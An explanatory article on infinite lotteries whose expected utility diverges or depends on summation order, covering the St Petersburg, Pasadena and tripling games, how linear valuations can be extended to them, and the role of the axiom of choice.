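# Infinite lotteries with divergent expected utility, and how preferences over them can be specified

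## What is an infinite lottery, and when does its expected utility fail to exist?

An infinite lottery is a probability distribution over infinitely many possible outcomes, each with a positive probability. Decision theorists normally rank lotteries by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. This always gives a number for a lottery with finitely many outcomes, but for an infinite lottery the products may not add up to any number. An agent can still prefer such a lottery to some things and prefer other things to it, but the utilities of the outcomes no longer determine those preferences. Much of the literature on infinite lotteries concerns what else, if anything, determines them.

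### Lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is anything that might finally happen to an agent, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. Utility assigns each outcome a number. These numbers must measure how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking alone has no meaningful average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to obtain them, using an agent who ranks holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in that order from worst to best. Amsterdam is given utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Bangkok's utility is then the probability of Cardiff in the lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff that the agent finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 gives Bangkok a utility of 4 and represents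 the same preferences.

A lottery specifies only outcomes and their probabilities. A gamble also specifies which state of the world leads to which outcome. "Win 1 on heads, lose 1 on tails" and "lose 1 on heads, win 1 on tails" are different gambles on a fair coin, but they give the same lottery.

A lottery's prizes can be other lotteries. Suppose one lottery pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, another pays 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a fair coin decides which of them the agent plays. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calculates that the result is a single lottery that pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.2. Such a combination is called a mixture. If the payoffs are utilities, the two original lotteries have expected utilities of 0.7 and 2.4, and the mixture has 1.55, halfway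 between them. A valuation of lotteries is linear if the value of any finite mixture is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Ranking lotteries by expected utility needs a defence, since an agent might care instead about, for example, the most likely prize or the worst one. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard defence by deriving the rule from conditions on preferences that do not mention averages. The usual modern version has four conditions.

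- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as a lottery with the same chance of A and otherwise C. The part that the two lotteries share makes no difference.
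- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity is the least obvious of these. It implies that an agent would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however terrible, for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who deny they would accept any chance of death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Many authors use a closely related condition, the Archimedean axiom, under which no lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. Both conditions allow ordinary real numbers to represent the agent's values.

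Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit.

The theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes because the second stage of its proof requires finiteness. The first stage derives a linear valuation from the axioms, and it works for any collection of lotteries that contains all its own finite mixtures, including collections with infinite lotteries. The second stage breaks a lottery into its outcomes. A lottery over three outcomes is a mixture of three certainties, so by linearity its value is the probability-weighted average of their utilities, which is its expected utility. An infinite lottery is not a finite mixture of certainties. After any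 finite number of outcomes are split off, another infinite lottery remains, and the axioms do not determine its value.

The History of Economic Thought Website ends its proof with a warning that the expected utility formula does not carry over to infinite lotteries without stronger or additional axioms. A forum post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, describes the belief that the four axioms are enough as a myth. An agent that obeys them maximises expected utility over every finite lottery, but the axioms do not determine how it values infinite ones.

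The axioms also permit utilities without an upper limit. An agent can assign the finite utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on to an endless series of outcomes and still satisfy every axiom on finite lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, continuity forces utility to be bounded, because no mixture could balance an outcome of infinite utility against two ordinary ones, but that argument excludes only outcomes whose own utility is infinite. Bounding utility is an additional assumption, commonly proposed to avoid the difficulties below.

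### Four ways for a sum to behave

Four lotteries show what can happen to the sum. In each, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize depends on the number of tosses, n. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n. Prizes are amounts of utility, and negative amounts are losses.

| Lottery | Prizes for n = 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Prizes times probabilities | Behaviour of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
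| Alternating counting numbers | 1, −2, 3, −4, … | 1/2 − 1/2 + 3/8 − 1/4 + … | 2/9 in any order |
| St Petersburg | 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | grows without limit |
| Pasadena | 2, −2, 8/3, −4, … | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | depends on the order |
| Tripling | 1, −3, 9, −27, … | 1/2 − 3/4 + 9/8 − 27/16 + … | swings ever more widely |

The lottery over the alternating counting numbers has an expected utility, although its prizes have no upper or lower limit. Its gains contribute 10/9 to the sum and its losses subtract 8/9, which leaves 2/9. Because both amounts are finite, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A sum like this is absolutely convergent, meaning that it still has a finite total when every minus sign becomes a plus. Here that total is 2. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, apply the same test to games, calling a game integrable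 if the probability-weighted sizes of its payoffs, ignoring their signs, have a finite sum. An integrable lottery has an expected utility in the ordinary sense. The other three lotteries in the table fail the test.

### The St Petersburg lottery

The St Petersburg lottery pays 2^n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the sum for the expected payoff, so the sum grows without bound. Yet every prize is finite, and the chance of winning no more than 4 is 3/4.

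Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter of 1713. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin and proposed, as a solution, that people value money by the use they can make of it. If the value of money grows as its square root, a game that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in coins is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar answer in 1738, using a logarithm instead of the square root. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Karl Menger (1934) with the observation that this solves only the original game. If the monetary prizes grow fast enough to offset the diminishing value of each extra coin, the expected utility diverges again. Modern authors therefore state the prizes directly in utility. If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, there are always outcomes good enough to build such a lottery.

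*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) sets out an argument that the lottery has no finite value, using expected values only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A shortened game that pays nothing if heads fails to appear in the first n tosses has finitely many outcomes and an expected value of exactly n. The full game never pays less than the shortened game and sometimes pays more, so anyone who prefers a gamble that is sure to do at least as well and may do better must value the full game above n. Since this holds for every n, no finite value is high enough. The argument needs that preference as an extra premise, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not contain it for infinite gambles.

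All the terms of the St Petersburg sum are positive, so it diverges to positive infinity whatever order they are added in. When a lottery's gains and losses both have infinite totals, the result depends on the order of addition.

### The Pasadena lottery

The best-known example of this kind comes from Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*. In their Pasadena game the player wins 2^n/n if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss, and pays 2^n/n if it comes on an even-numbered one. Multiplying by the probabilities cancels the powers of two and leaves

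1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. But the positive terms alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) sum to infinity, and the negative terms alone sum to negative infinity. The series is conditionally convergent, which means it has a finite sum only because gains and losses offset each other, and that sum depends on the order of the terms.

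To see this, take one positive term and then two negative ones, over and over:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term still appears exactly once. Combining the positive term in each group of three with the first negative term after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …, which is the original series with every term halved, so the total drops from about 0.693 to about 0.347.

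Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of any conditionally convergent series can be reordered to add up to any number. Other orders make the total grow to plus infinity, fall to minus infinity, or never settle. For example, the Pasadena terms add up to 1.5 if one adds positive terms until the running total exceeds 1.5, then negative terms until it falls below 1.5, and continues in the same way.

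| Terms added | Running total |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 | 1.533 |
| − 1/2 | 1.033 |
| + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 + 1/15 | 1.522 |
| − 1/4 | 1.272 |
| + 1/17 + 1/19 + 1/21 + 1/23 + 1/25 | 1.514 |
| − 1/6 | 1.348 |

The positive terms never run out, because their sum eventually exceeds any number, and neither do the negative terms, because their sum eventually falls below any number. The running total differs from 1.5 by at most the size of the term that last carried it across. Since the terms shrink towards zero, so does this gap. The same procedure would work for a target of −40 or a million, but more slowly.

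This fact about series is familiar to mathematicians, but Nover and Hájek thought it a serious problem for decision theory, because a lottery comes with no order in which to add its terms. They imagine the rules of the game written on a stack of cards, one for each toss on which the first head might come. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game is the same, since every card still pairs the same result with the same payoff. Yet a player who adds the terms card by card may now get a different total, and a suitable order would make that total as high or as low as anyone wished.

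The order of the coin tosses is a weak reason for adding the terms in that order, because a single dart can replace the coin. A dart thrown at a line of length 1 lands in the first half with probability 1/2, in the next quarter with probability 1/4, and so on. If the payoffs are attached to those intervals, the player faces the same probabilities of the same prizes without a sequence of tosses. Sprenger and Heesen print the game's payoffs as a list that runs on forever in both directions, with losses to the left and gains to the right, so that no entry comes first. A defender of ln 2 could insist that the coin game and the dart game differ in value, but would then have to explain why an agent who cares only about prizes should care whether a coin or a dart determines them.

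The standard mathematical treatment avoids the choice of order by declaring the expected utility undefined. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes the consequences for an agent who goes by expectations alone. Such an agent cannot rank the Pasadena game against a certain prize of 100, and so may choose either. Some people could accept that. It is harder to accept that the agent also cannot rank the Pasadena game against the Altadena game, which has the same probabilities but pays one unit more in every case. Altadena is clearly better, but its expected utility is also undefined, so comparing expected utilities gives no reason to choose it.

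Nover and Hájek also considered excluding the game by limiting decision theory to finitely many states of the world or to bounded utilities. They rejected both limits and concluded that the paradox was still unsolved.

### The tripling lottery

The tripling lottery pays +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each prize is three times the size of the one before and half as likely, so each term of the sum is one and a half times as large as its predecessor, with the opposite sign. The first four partial sums are

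0.5, −0.25, 0.875, −0.8125

and after N terms the sum is (1 − (−1.5)^N)/5. The partial sums fall alternately above and below 1/5, each time half as far away again as before. After 20 terms the total is about −665, and one more term takes it to about +998.

In this lottery, the player wins with probability 2/3 and loses with probability 1/3, and the payoff is either +1 or −3 with probability 3/4. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains sum to infinity and so do the losses, so the expected utility is undefined for the same reason as in the Pasadena game.

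Reordering has a different effect on the tripling lottery. If two positive terms come before each negative one, the running totals after the first three rounds are about 0.9, 7.4 and 45.3, and they keep rising without limit. If two negative terms come before each positive one, the total falls without limit. No order makes the sum settle on a finite number, because the terms would eventually have to become small, and only a few terms of this series are small. Riemann's theorem therefore does not apply. Unlike the Pasadena game, which has too many candidate values, the tripling lottery has no finite candidate if adding up terms is the only way to find one.

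Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, nevertheless claimed in an online discussion that this lottery "can be assigned any expected value whatsoever". Demski holds that an agent with unbounded utility may value the tripling lottery at 0, at 1/5 or at minus a million, within some limits of consistency, and that this value is a further fact about the agent's preferences, not determined by the utilities of the individual outcomes. No rearrangement of the terms yields any of these numbers, so the freedom Demski describes would have to come from how little the axioms require of an agent when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

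## How can a lottery with no expected utility be given any value?

An agent can value the tripling lottery at any number because a lottery's value need not be a sum. Reordering the lottery's terms cannot explain this freedom. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain how the value of a finite mixture depends on the values of its parts, but they include no rule for infinite sums. The agent can therefore keep expected utility wherever it exists, choose a number for the tripling lottery, and value every other lottery without violating an axiom. Mathematically, the agent extends a linear function from a smaller space to a larger one.

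### Lotteries as vectors

For simplicity, suppose that every prize is a whole number of units of utility, and that outcomes with the same utility count as the same outcome. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, one for each whole number. The tripling lottery, T, assigns probability 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to −3, 1/8 to 9, and so on, and 0 to every other whole number.

Lists like these are vectors, because we can add them place by place and multiply them by numbers. A fair coin toss between lotteries A and B is the vector ½A + ½B, and subtraction undoes this mixing. For example, the first toss in T decides between a guaranteed prize of 1, written [1], and a remaining lottery R, which pays −3, 9, −27 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. So T = ½[1] + ½R, and therefore R = 2T − [1].

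Most vectors are not lotteries, because their entries can be negative or fail to add up to 1. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) uses the same device and calls the extra vectors "imaginary" sums and differences of lotteries, which only aid calculation and have no meaning for decisions.

Like a lottery, a vector is integrable if the size of each entry times the size of its prize, added up over all entries, gives a finite sum. Adding two integrable vectors gives another, and so does multiplying one by a number, so the integrable vectors form a subspace. Expected utility is linear on this subspace because absolutely convergent sums can be added term by term.

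### Choosing the value

T and all its nonzero multiples lie outside the subspace of integrable vectors. Roughly, the subspace is like the floor of a room, and T is like a point above it. A linear function's values on the floor do not determine its value at T, but together with its value at T, they determine its values throughout the room.

The proof considers all vectors of the form A + tT, where A is integrable and t is a number. Each of them has only one such form. If A + tT and B + sT are the same vector, then A − B = (s − t)T. The left side is integrable, and the right side is integrable only if s = t, in which case A = B as well. Now let c be any number, and use this rule:

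value of (A + tT) = expected utility of A + t × c

Because each vector has only one such form, the rule gives each vector only one value. The rule is linear, agrees with expected utility whenever t is 0, and gives T the value c. The argument works for every c.

This is a case of a more general fact, which Larson and Shelah (2026) recall as background in *Discontinuous homomorphisms without Hamel bases*. If two functions preserve addition, each on its own collection of vectors closed under addition and subtraction, they combine into a single such function exactly when they agree wherever the collections overlap. Here one function is expected utility on the integrable vectors, and the other gives each multiple tT the value tc. The collections share only the zero vector, to which both functions give 0, so the two functions can be combined.

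### An agent who values the lottery at 7

Suppose an agent finds T exactly as good as a guaranteed utility of 7, and so ranks it above a guaranteed 6 and below a guaranteed 8. A gamble with a one-half chance of T and a one-half chance of 0 is then worth half of 7 plus half of 0, which is 3.5.

Raising the first prize from 1 to 3 moves a probability of 1/2 from the prize of 1 to the prize of 3. The new lottery is T − ½[1] + ½[3], and its value is 7 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 8. The increase of 1 matches a half chance of two extra units, although neither lottery has an expected utility.

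Valuing T at 7 also determines the value of the rest of the game at each stage. If the first toss is tails, the agent holds R, which equals 2T − [1] and so is worth 13. The same calculation gives the values at later stages. The last column shows the values for another agent, who finds T exactly as good as 0.

| Tails so far | Prizes still possible | Value if T is worth 7 | Value if T is worth 0 |
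|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −3, 9, … | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | −3, 9, −27, … | 13 | −1 |
| 2 | 9, −27, 81, … | 29 | 1 |
| 3 | −27, 81, −243, … | 49 | −7 |
| 4 | 81, −243, 729, … | 125 | 13 |

Each value is halfway between the next prize and the value one row down. For the first agent, 7 is halfway between 1 and 13, and 13 is halfway between −3 and 29. The gap between the two agents' values doubles with each toss because each toss halves the probability that the game is still going. Adding up the prizes can't show that either agent has made a mistake, because what remains at every stage is another infinite lottery with no expected utility. After ten tails, the agents' values differ by 7,168 units, while the next prize is 59,049 units.

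### Combinations of values that break the axioms

The agent may give T any value, but that choice constrains the values of some related lotteries. Suppose the agent values T at 7, and assigns a value of 4 to a lottery that gives T with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Since T is as good as a guaranteed 7, independence makes this lottery as good as one that gives 7 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The second lottery has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of 3.5. Valuing the first at 4 would mean preferring it to the second, which violates independence.

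An agent who values T at 7 both before and after its first prize rises from 1 to 3 also violates independence. Both lotteries give a half chance of R and differ only in the prize for heads, so independence requires an agent who prefers 3 to 1 to prefer the lottery with the higher prize.

The value of T constrains the values of other lotteries less. Let M be the mirror image of T, which pays −1, 3, −9, 27 and so on with the same probabilities. T and M have no prizes in common, so the losses of one cannot cancel the gains of the other, and no combination of them is integrable unless both weights are zero. The agent can therefore value T at 7 and M at −7, or both at 7, or M at a million. These two values determine the value of a fair coin toss between T and M, which must be halfway between them. If both are worth 7, the coin toss is worth 7, even though its prizes are symmetric around 0.

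Suppose an agent chooses values c₁, c₂ and so on for lotteries L₁, L₂ and so on. Whenever a finite combination t₁L₁ + … + tₙLₙ is integrable, its expected utility must equal t₁c₁ + … + tₙcₙ. For instance, 2T − R is the certain prize of 1, so twice the value of T minus the value of R must be 1. If this condition holds for every integrable combination, the argument that gave T its value extends to all the chosen values together.

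The test permits preferences that seem unreasonable. Adding 1 to every prize of T gives a lottery that pays 2, −2, 10, −26 and so on. This lottery has no prizes in common with T, and the axioms allow an agent who values T at 7 to value the improved version at −100. Terrence Fine proved a similar result, reported by Hájek and Nover (2008) in *Complex Expectations*, that any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with the standard axioms. Excluding such preferences therefore requires a further principle, such as dominance.

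### Extending the valuation to every lottery

The rule for A + tT leaves many lotteries without a value, including M and the improved version of T. The agent can add these one at a time, choosing a value for each lottery that lies outside the space covered so far. But no sequence of such steps reaches every non-integrable lottery, because there are too many to list.

A Hamel basis lets us assign values to all of these lotteries at once. Howard and Tachtsis (2017), in *On infinite-dimensional Banach spaces and weak forms of the axiom of choice*, give the usual definition: a set of vectors such that every vector in the space can be written in exactly one way as a finite combination of them. We start with a basis for the integrable vectors, add T, and then add further vectors until the basis spans the whole space. We assign each integrable basis vector its expected utility, T the value c, and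 each remaining basis vector any number, such as 0. Linearity then determines the value of every lottery. Because the combinations are finite, this calculation never involves an infinite sum.

It remains to check the four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because every lottery's value is a real number, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger one. For independence, suppose B is worth at least as much as A. A lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is worth p times the value of B plus (1 − p) times the value of C, which is at least what one gets with A in place of B. For continuity, suppose B lies strictly between A and C in value. The mixture that gives C with probability

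(value of B − value of A) / (value of C − value of A)

and otherwise A is worth exactly as much as B. An agent who values T at 7, for example, finds a certain 5 exactly as good as a 5/7 chance of T, otherwise 0.

Conversely, every agent who satisfies the four axioms over all lotteries has a linear valuation, by the first stage of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. This valuation need not agree with expected utility on the integrable lotteries. According to *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges* (O'Callaghan, 2016), Herstein and Milnor found the conditions for a linear valuation in an abstract setting for mixtures.

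### Mennen's construction

Alex Mennen gave a version of this argument on the forum LessWrong, in *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, to refute the belief that preferences over finite lotteries determine preferences over infinite ones. The construction takes a countable list of outcomes and a basis that contains, for each outcome, the lottery that yields it with certainty. The basis also contains one lottery that spreads its probability over infinitely many of the outcomes. An agent can choose the value of each basis vector freely, so it could give every outcome the value 0 and the infinite lottery the value 1.

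Besides leaving the value of T open, the axioms do not force an agent to follow expected utility even for infinite lotteries that have one. Mennen's infinite lottery is integrable and has an expected utility of 0, yet an agent who values it at 1 satisfies all four axioms. Starting from the integrable vectors, as above, is therefore an additional decision to keep expected utility where it exists.

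There is a good reason for that decision. Suppose an infinite lottery gives its outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the outcome depends on when a tossed coin first lands heads. If the whole lottery is worth 1 and each outcome is worth 0, then after ten tails the rest of the lottery must be worth 1,024, although every outcome still possible is worth 0. Each further tail doubles that value, taking it further from anything the lottery could pay. With T, the prizes grow faster than the adjustment that a chosen value requires.

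Mennen proposed a separate principle, the "extended von Neumann–Morgenstern hypothesis", under which a rational agent maximises expected utility over all lotteries, finite or infinite. An agent with unbounded utilities cannot satisfy it, because some lotteries then have no expected utility. The extension argument requires only a weaker version for integrable lotteries.

Goodsell derives the weaker version from a condition called L1 continuity and other axioms. Under L1 continuity, if lotteries that are each at least as good as X come arbitrarily close to L, then L is also at least as good as X. The distance between two lotteries is the average difference between their prizes when the prizes are matched up to make that average as small as possible.

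The lottery over the alternating counting numbers 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on has an expected utility of 2/9. A version that pays 0 if the first ten tosses are all tails has finitely many outcomes and lies within about 0.012 of the full lottery. Longer versions come closer still, so the values of finite lotteries determine the value of the full one. Cutting T short does not determine its value in this way, because every finite version is infinitely far from T.

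### Three spaces and two meanings of continuity

A commenter on Mennen's post restated the issue by distinguishing three spaces built from an infinite list of outcomes. The smallest contains only finite combinations of outcomes. A larger one also contains infinite combinations if the absolute values of their coefficients have a finite sum. The largest contains infinite combinations with any coefficients.

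Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes linear functions on the smallest space, where the values of the outcomes completely determine each function. Infinite lotteries belong to the larger space with finite coefficient sums, since their probabilities add up to 1. A linear function on this larger space only has to respect finite combinations, so the values of the outcomes no longer determine it.

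The commenter added that a linear function on this space does respect infinite combinations if it is continuous, but that continuity forces utility to be bounded. Continuity here means that if a sequence of lotteries approaches some lottery, in the sense that the total difference between their probabilities shrinks to zero, then their values approach its value too. The continuity axiom is a different condition, which concerns mixtures of two given lotteries.

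Simple lotteries with two outcomes show why unbounded utilities rule this out. A lottery with a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ, and otherwise 0, approaches a certain 0 in the sense just described as n grows, yet it is always worth 1. An agent with unbounded utilities who values every lottery must therefore do so with a discontinuous linear function, even though the agent satisfies the continuity axiom. Goodsell's condition avoids the conflict because it measures distance using the sizes of prizes as well as their probabilities, so these lotteries stay at a distance of 1 from a certain 0.

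### The axiom of choice

Extending the valuation to every lottery depends on a basis, and the proof that the basis exists uses the axiom of choice. This axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that selects one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for the selection. Howard and Tachtsis cite a theorem of Blass that, given the other standard axioms of set theory (ZF), the axiom of choice is equivalent to the statement that every vector space has a basis.

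Mennen asked whether anyone could construct such an agent without the axiom of choice. Work in set theory implies that no one can. Karagila (2012), in *The Axiom of Choice and Self-Duality of Vector Spaces*, replaces the axiom with two other assumptions. One is dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. The other is that every set of real numbers has the Baire property, a regularity that all the sets of everyday analysis have. Solovay and Shelah built models of set theory in which both assumptions hold.

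In those models, every linear function from a Banach space to the real numbers is continuous. A Banach space is a vector space with a measure of length and no missing limits. The infinite lotteries lie in one such space, and any linear valuation of all lotteries extends to that space in exactly one way, because each vector in it is a difference between multiples of two lotteries. So the belief that Mennen corrected would be true in those models, because an agent who satisfies the four axioms over all lotteries would have bounded utilities and maximise expected utility.

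The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) describes a more general form of this obstacle. ZF alone cannot prove that there is an unbounded (equivalently, discontinuous) linear operator on a Banach space.

Nobody can state a rule for valuing every lottery and prove, from ZF and dependent choice alone, that it satisfies the four axioms and allows unbounded utilities. Such a proof would also hold in Solovay's model, where no such valuation exists. With the axiom of choice, one can prove that complete valuations with unbounded utilities exist, but the proof gives no procedure for finding the value of an arbitrary lottery.

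Constructivist mathematicians accept an object only if there is a way to construct it. According to Goodsell, Lauwers showed in *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (2016) that constructivists cannot accept completeness alongside the other usual assumptions about unbounded utility. Completeness is the only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that requires a value for every lottery, so an agent can avoid the problem by leaving some lotteries unranked.

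### How much choice the proof needs

The commenter on Mennen's post correctly guessed that the existence of such agents is independent of ZF but weaker than the full axiom of choice. ZF does not prove that these agents exist, because they do not exist in Solovay's and Shelah's models, and it does not refute their existence, because the axiom of choice implies that they exist.

For the other part, it is enough that the real numbers have a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty set of them has a first member. A single real number can encode a lottery over whole-number prizes, so the well-ordering also puts those lotteries in order. The agent can then go through them in that order and assign 0 to every lottery whose value does not already follow from the earlier ones. The only difficulty is obtaining the ordering. Howard and Tachtsis construct a model in which the real numbers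 have a well-ordering but the Hahn–Banach theorem, a consequence of the axiom of choice, fails, so assuming the well-ordering is strictly weaker than assuming the axiom of choice.

The commenter also mentioned that the ultrafilter lemma, another weak form of the axiom of choice, yields similar objects. An ultrafilter on the whole numbers sorts all sets of whole numbers consistently into large and small, and the useful ultrafilters count every finite set as small. One such ultrafilter is not enough to produce the agent. Larson and Zapletal (2018) show why in *Discontinuous homomorphisms, selectors and automorphisms of the complex field*, assuming a weak form of choice.

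Any discontinuous function that respects addition between two separable Banach spaces (a class that includes the space of lotteries here) yields a set containing exactly one member of each family of real numbers that differ by rational numbers. Vitali used such a set as the classic example of a set with no well-defined length. Di Prisco and Todorcevic earlier gave a model that contains a suitable ultrafilter but no such set, so in that model no agent with unbounded utilities values every lottery. This does not show that the full ultrafilter lemma is too weak to guarantee such an agent, because the lemma supplies far more than this single ultrafilter.

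The existence of a basis may be a stronger assumption than the proof requires. Larson and Shelah construct a model with dependent choice in which some discontinuous function on the real numbers respects addition, but the real numbers have no basis over the rational numbers. Such functions are simpler than valuations of lotteries, so this result suggests, but does not prove, that a basis is unnecessary.

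### Valuing one lottery without the axiom of choice

None of this affects the step that gives T its value. The rule for A + tT is explicit, and it covers every integrable lottery, T itself, every finite mixture of these, and every lottery made by changing finitely many of T's prizes. Subtracting some multiple tT from such a lottery leaves an integrable vector A, and the lottery's value is the expected utility of A plus tc. With c = 7, a 10% chance of T and a 90% chance of the alternating counting numbers is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.9.

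An agent who also wants to value M must specify one more number, and valuing the improved version of T requires another. For any finite list of lotteries, the agent only has to choose values consistent with the integrable combinations among them. The axiom of choice matters only when an agent with unbounded utilities must value every possible lottery.

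## What must preferences contain beyond a utility for each world?

Besides a utility for each world, an agent's preferences must contain one number for each independent class of lotteries that have no expected utility. For example, two agents, Ana and Ben, can agree about the probability of every sequence of coin tosses, the utility of every possible world, and the value of every integrable lottery, and still value the tripling lottery, T, differently, Ana at 7 and Ben at −2.

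Given a choice between T and a guaranteed 0, Ana therefore takes T and Ben takes the 0. Ana would give up as much as 7 units of utility to have T, while Ben, if he already held it, would give up as much as 2 to get rid of it. An observer who knew only their probabilities and their utilities for worlds could not predict either choice. Ana and Ben use the same zero and the same unit, so a difference in scale does not explain their disagreement.

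### One number for each independent class

Two lotteries belong to the same class if the difference between them, as vectors, is integrable. T is in the same class as the version whose first prize is 3 instead of 1, since the two differ only in that prize, which has probability one half. The integrable lotteries form one class, and expected utility already gives their values.

The value of T determines the value of every other lottery in its class, because each is worth as much as T plus an expected utility on which Ana and Ben agree. They therefore disagree by exactly 9 about the value of every lottery in the class.

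Some classes depend on others. A fair coin toss between T and a guaranteed 0 lies outside T's class, because subtracting it from T leaves a multiple of T, but linearity makes it worth half as much as T. Classes are independent if none of them can be reached from the others by finite combinations and integrable adjustments. T's mirror image, M, is independent of T, so Ana and Ben must each choose a second number for M. An agent who ranks every lottery needs enough independent classes to generate all the others, and a number for one lottery in each.

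There are very many of these classes. Suppose a bent coin lands tails with probability q, and the prizes are still 1, −3, 9, −27, .... The lottery has no expected utility if q is 1/3 or more, and each such q gives a class independent of the others. In any finite combination of these lotteries, the terms of the one with the largest q eventually outweigh the rest, and they do not shrink. So Ana needs one number for a coin with a 50% chance of tails, another for a 51% chance, and so on for every chance from 1/3 up to 1.

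Specifying preferences over even a single game can require several numbers. In T, the first head comes on an odd toss with probability 2/3, which leaves a lottery over 1, 9, 81 and so on, and on an even toss with probability 1/3, which leaves a lottery over −3, −27, −243 and so on. Neither lottery has an expected utility. Linearity requires only that two thirds of the first lottery's value plus one third of the second's equal 7, Ana's value for T. She could value them at 12 and −3. She could also value them at 0 and 21, even though every prize in the second lottery is a loss.

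### Where the extra value sits

Let Eₙ be the event that the first n tosses all land tails, and let V(Eₙ) be the value of the game to an agent who has just seen this happen. Before any toss, the value is c, which is 7 for Ana and −2 for Ben. After n − 1 tails, the next toss either pays (−3)ⁿ⁻¹ or leads to Eₙ, each with probability 1/2. By linearity,

V(Eₙ₋₁) = ½(−3)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½V(Eₙ)

and therefore

V(Eₙ) = 2V(Eₙ₋₁) − (−3)ⁿ⁻¹.

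Dividing by 2ⁿ shows what happens over many tosses:

V(Eₙ)/2ⁿ = V(Eₙ₋₁)/2ⁿ⁻¹ − (−3)ⁿ⁻¹/2ⁿ.

The last term is the nth prize times its probability. Each step subtracts one more term of the sum for T, so after n steps

V(Eₙ) = 2ⁿ(c − Sₙ),

where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms. Since Eₙ has probability 1/2ⁿ, the unfinished part of the game contributes c − Sₙ to the value of the whole.

| Tosses, n | Contribution of the first n prizes, Sₙ | Contribution of the rest for Ana | Contribution of the rest for Ben |
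|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 7.25 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 6.125 | −2.875 |
| 10 | −11.33 | 18.33 | 9.33 |
| 20 | −664.85 | 671.85 | 662.85 |

Ana and Ben agree on every entry in the second column and differ only about the unfinished part. That difference is still 9 after 20 tosses, when the chance that the game is still going is less than one in a million.

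If an agent values the lottery over the alternating counting numbers at its expected utility of 2/9, the contribution of the unfinished part shrinks to 0 as the tosses continue. For T, valued at c, the contribution after n tosses is c − 1/5 + (−1.5)ⁿ/5, which swings ever more widely and never settles at 0, whatever c is. For example, if the agent values T at 0.5, the unfinished part contributes 0 after one toss and 0.75 after two.

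The only sequence that belongs to every Eₙ is endless tails, which has probability 0. Ana and Ben could give that world any finite utility without changing a sum, because the utility would be multiplied by 0. So the 9 units that separate them belong to the events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each of which contains infinitely many of the possible stopping points, rather than to any world.

### A failure of countable additivity

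The contribution of an event is its probability times its value. If two events cannot both happen, the contribution of "one or the other" is the sum of their contributions, and the same holds for any finite number of events. Countable additivity extends this rule to an endless list of events. Ana and Ben break the extended rule because the events "first head on toss 1", "first head on toss 2" and so on make up the whole game, apart from endless tails, but their contributions do not add up to 7, −2 or any other number.

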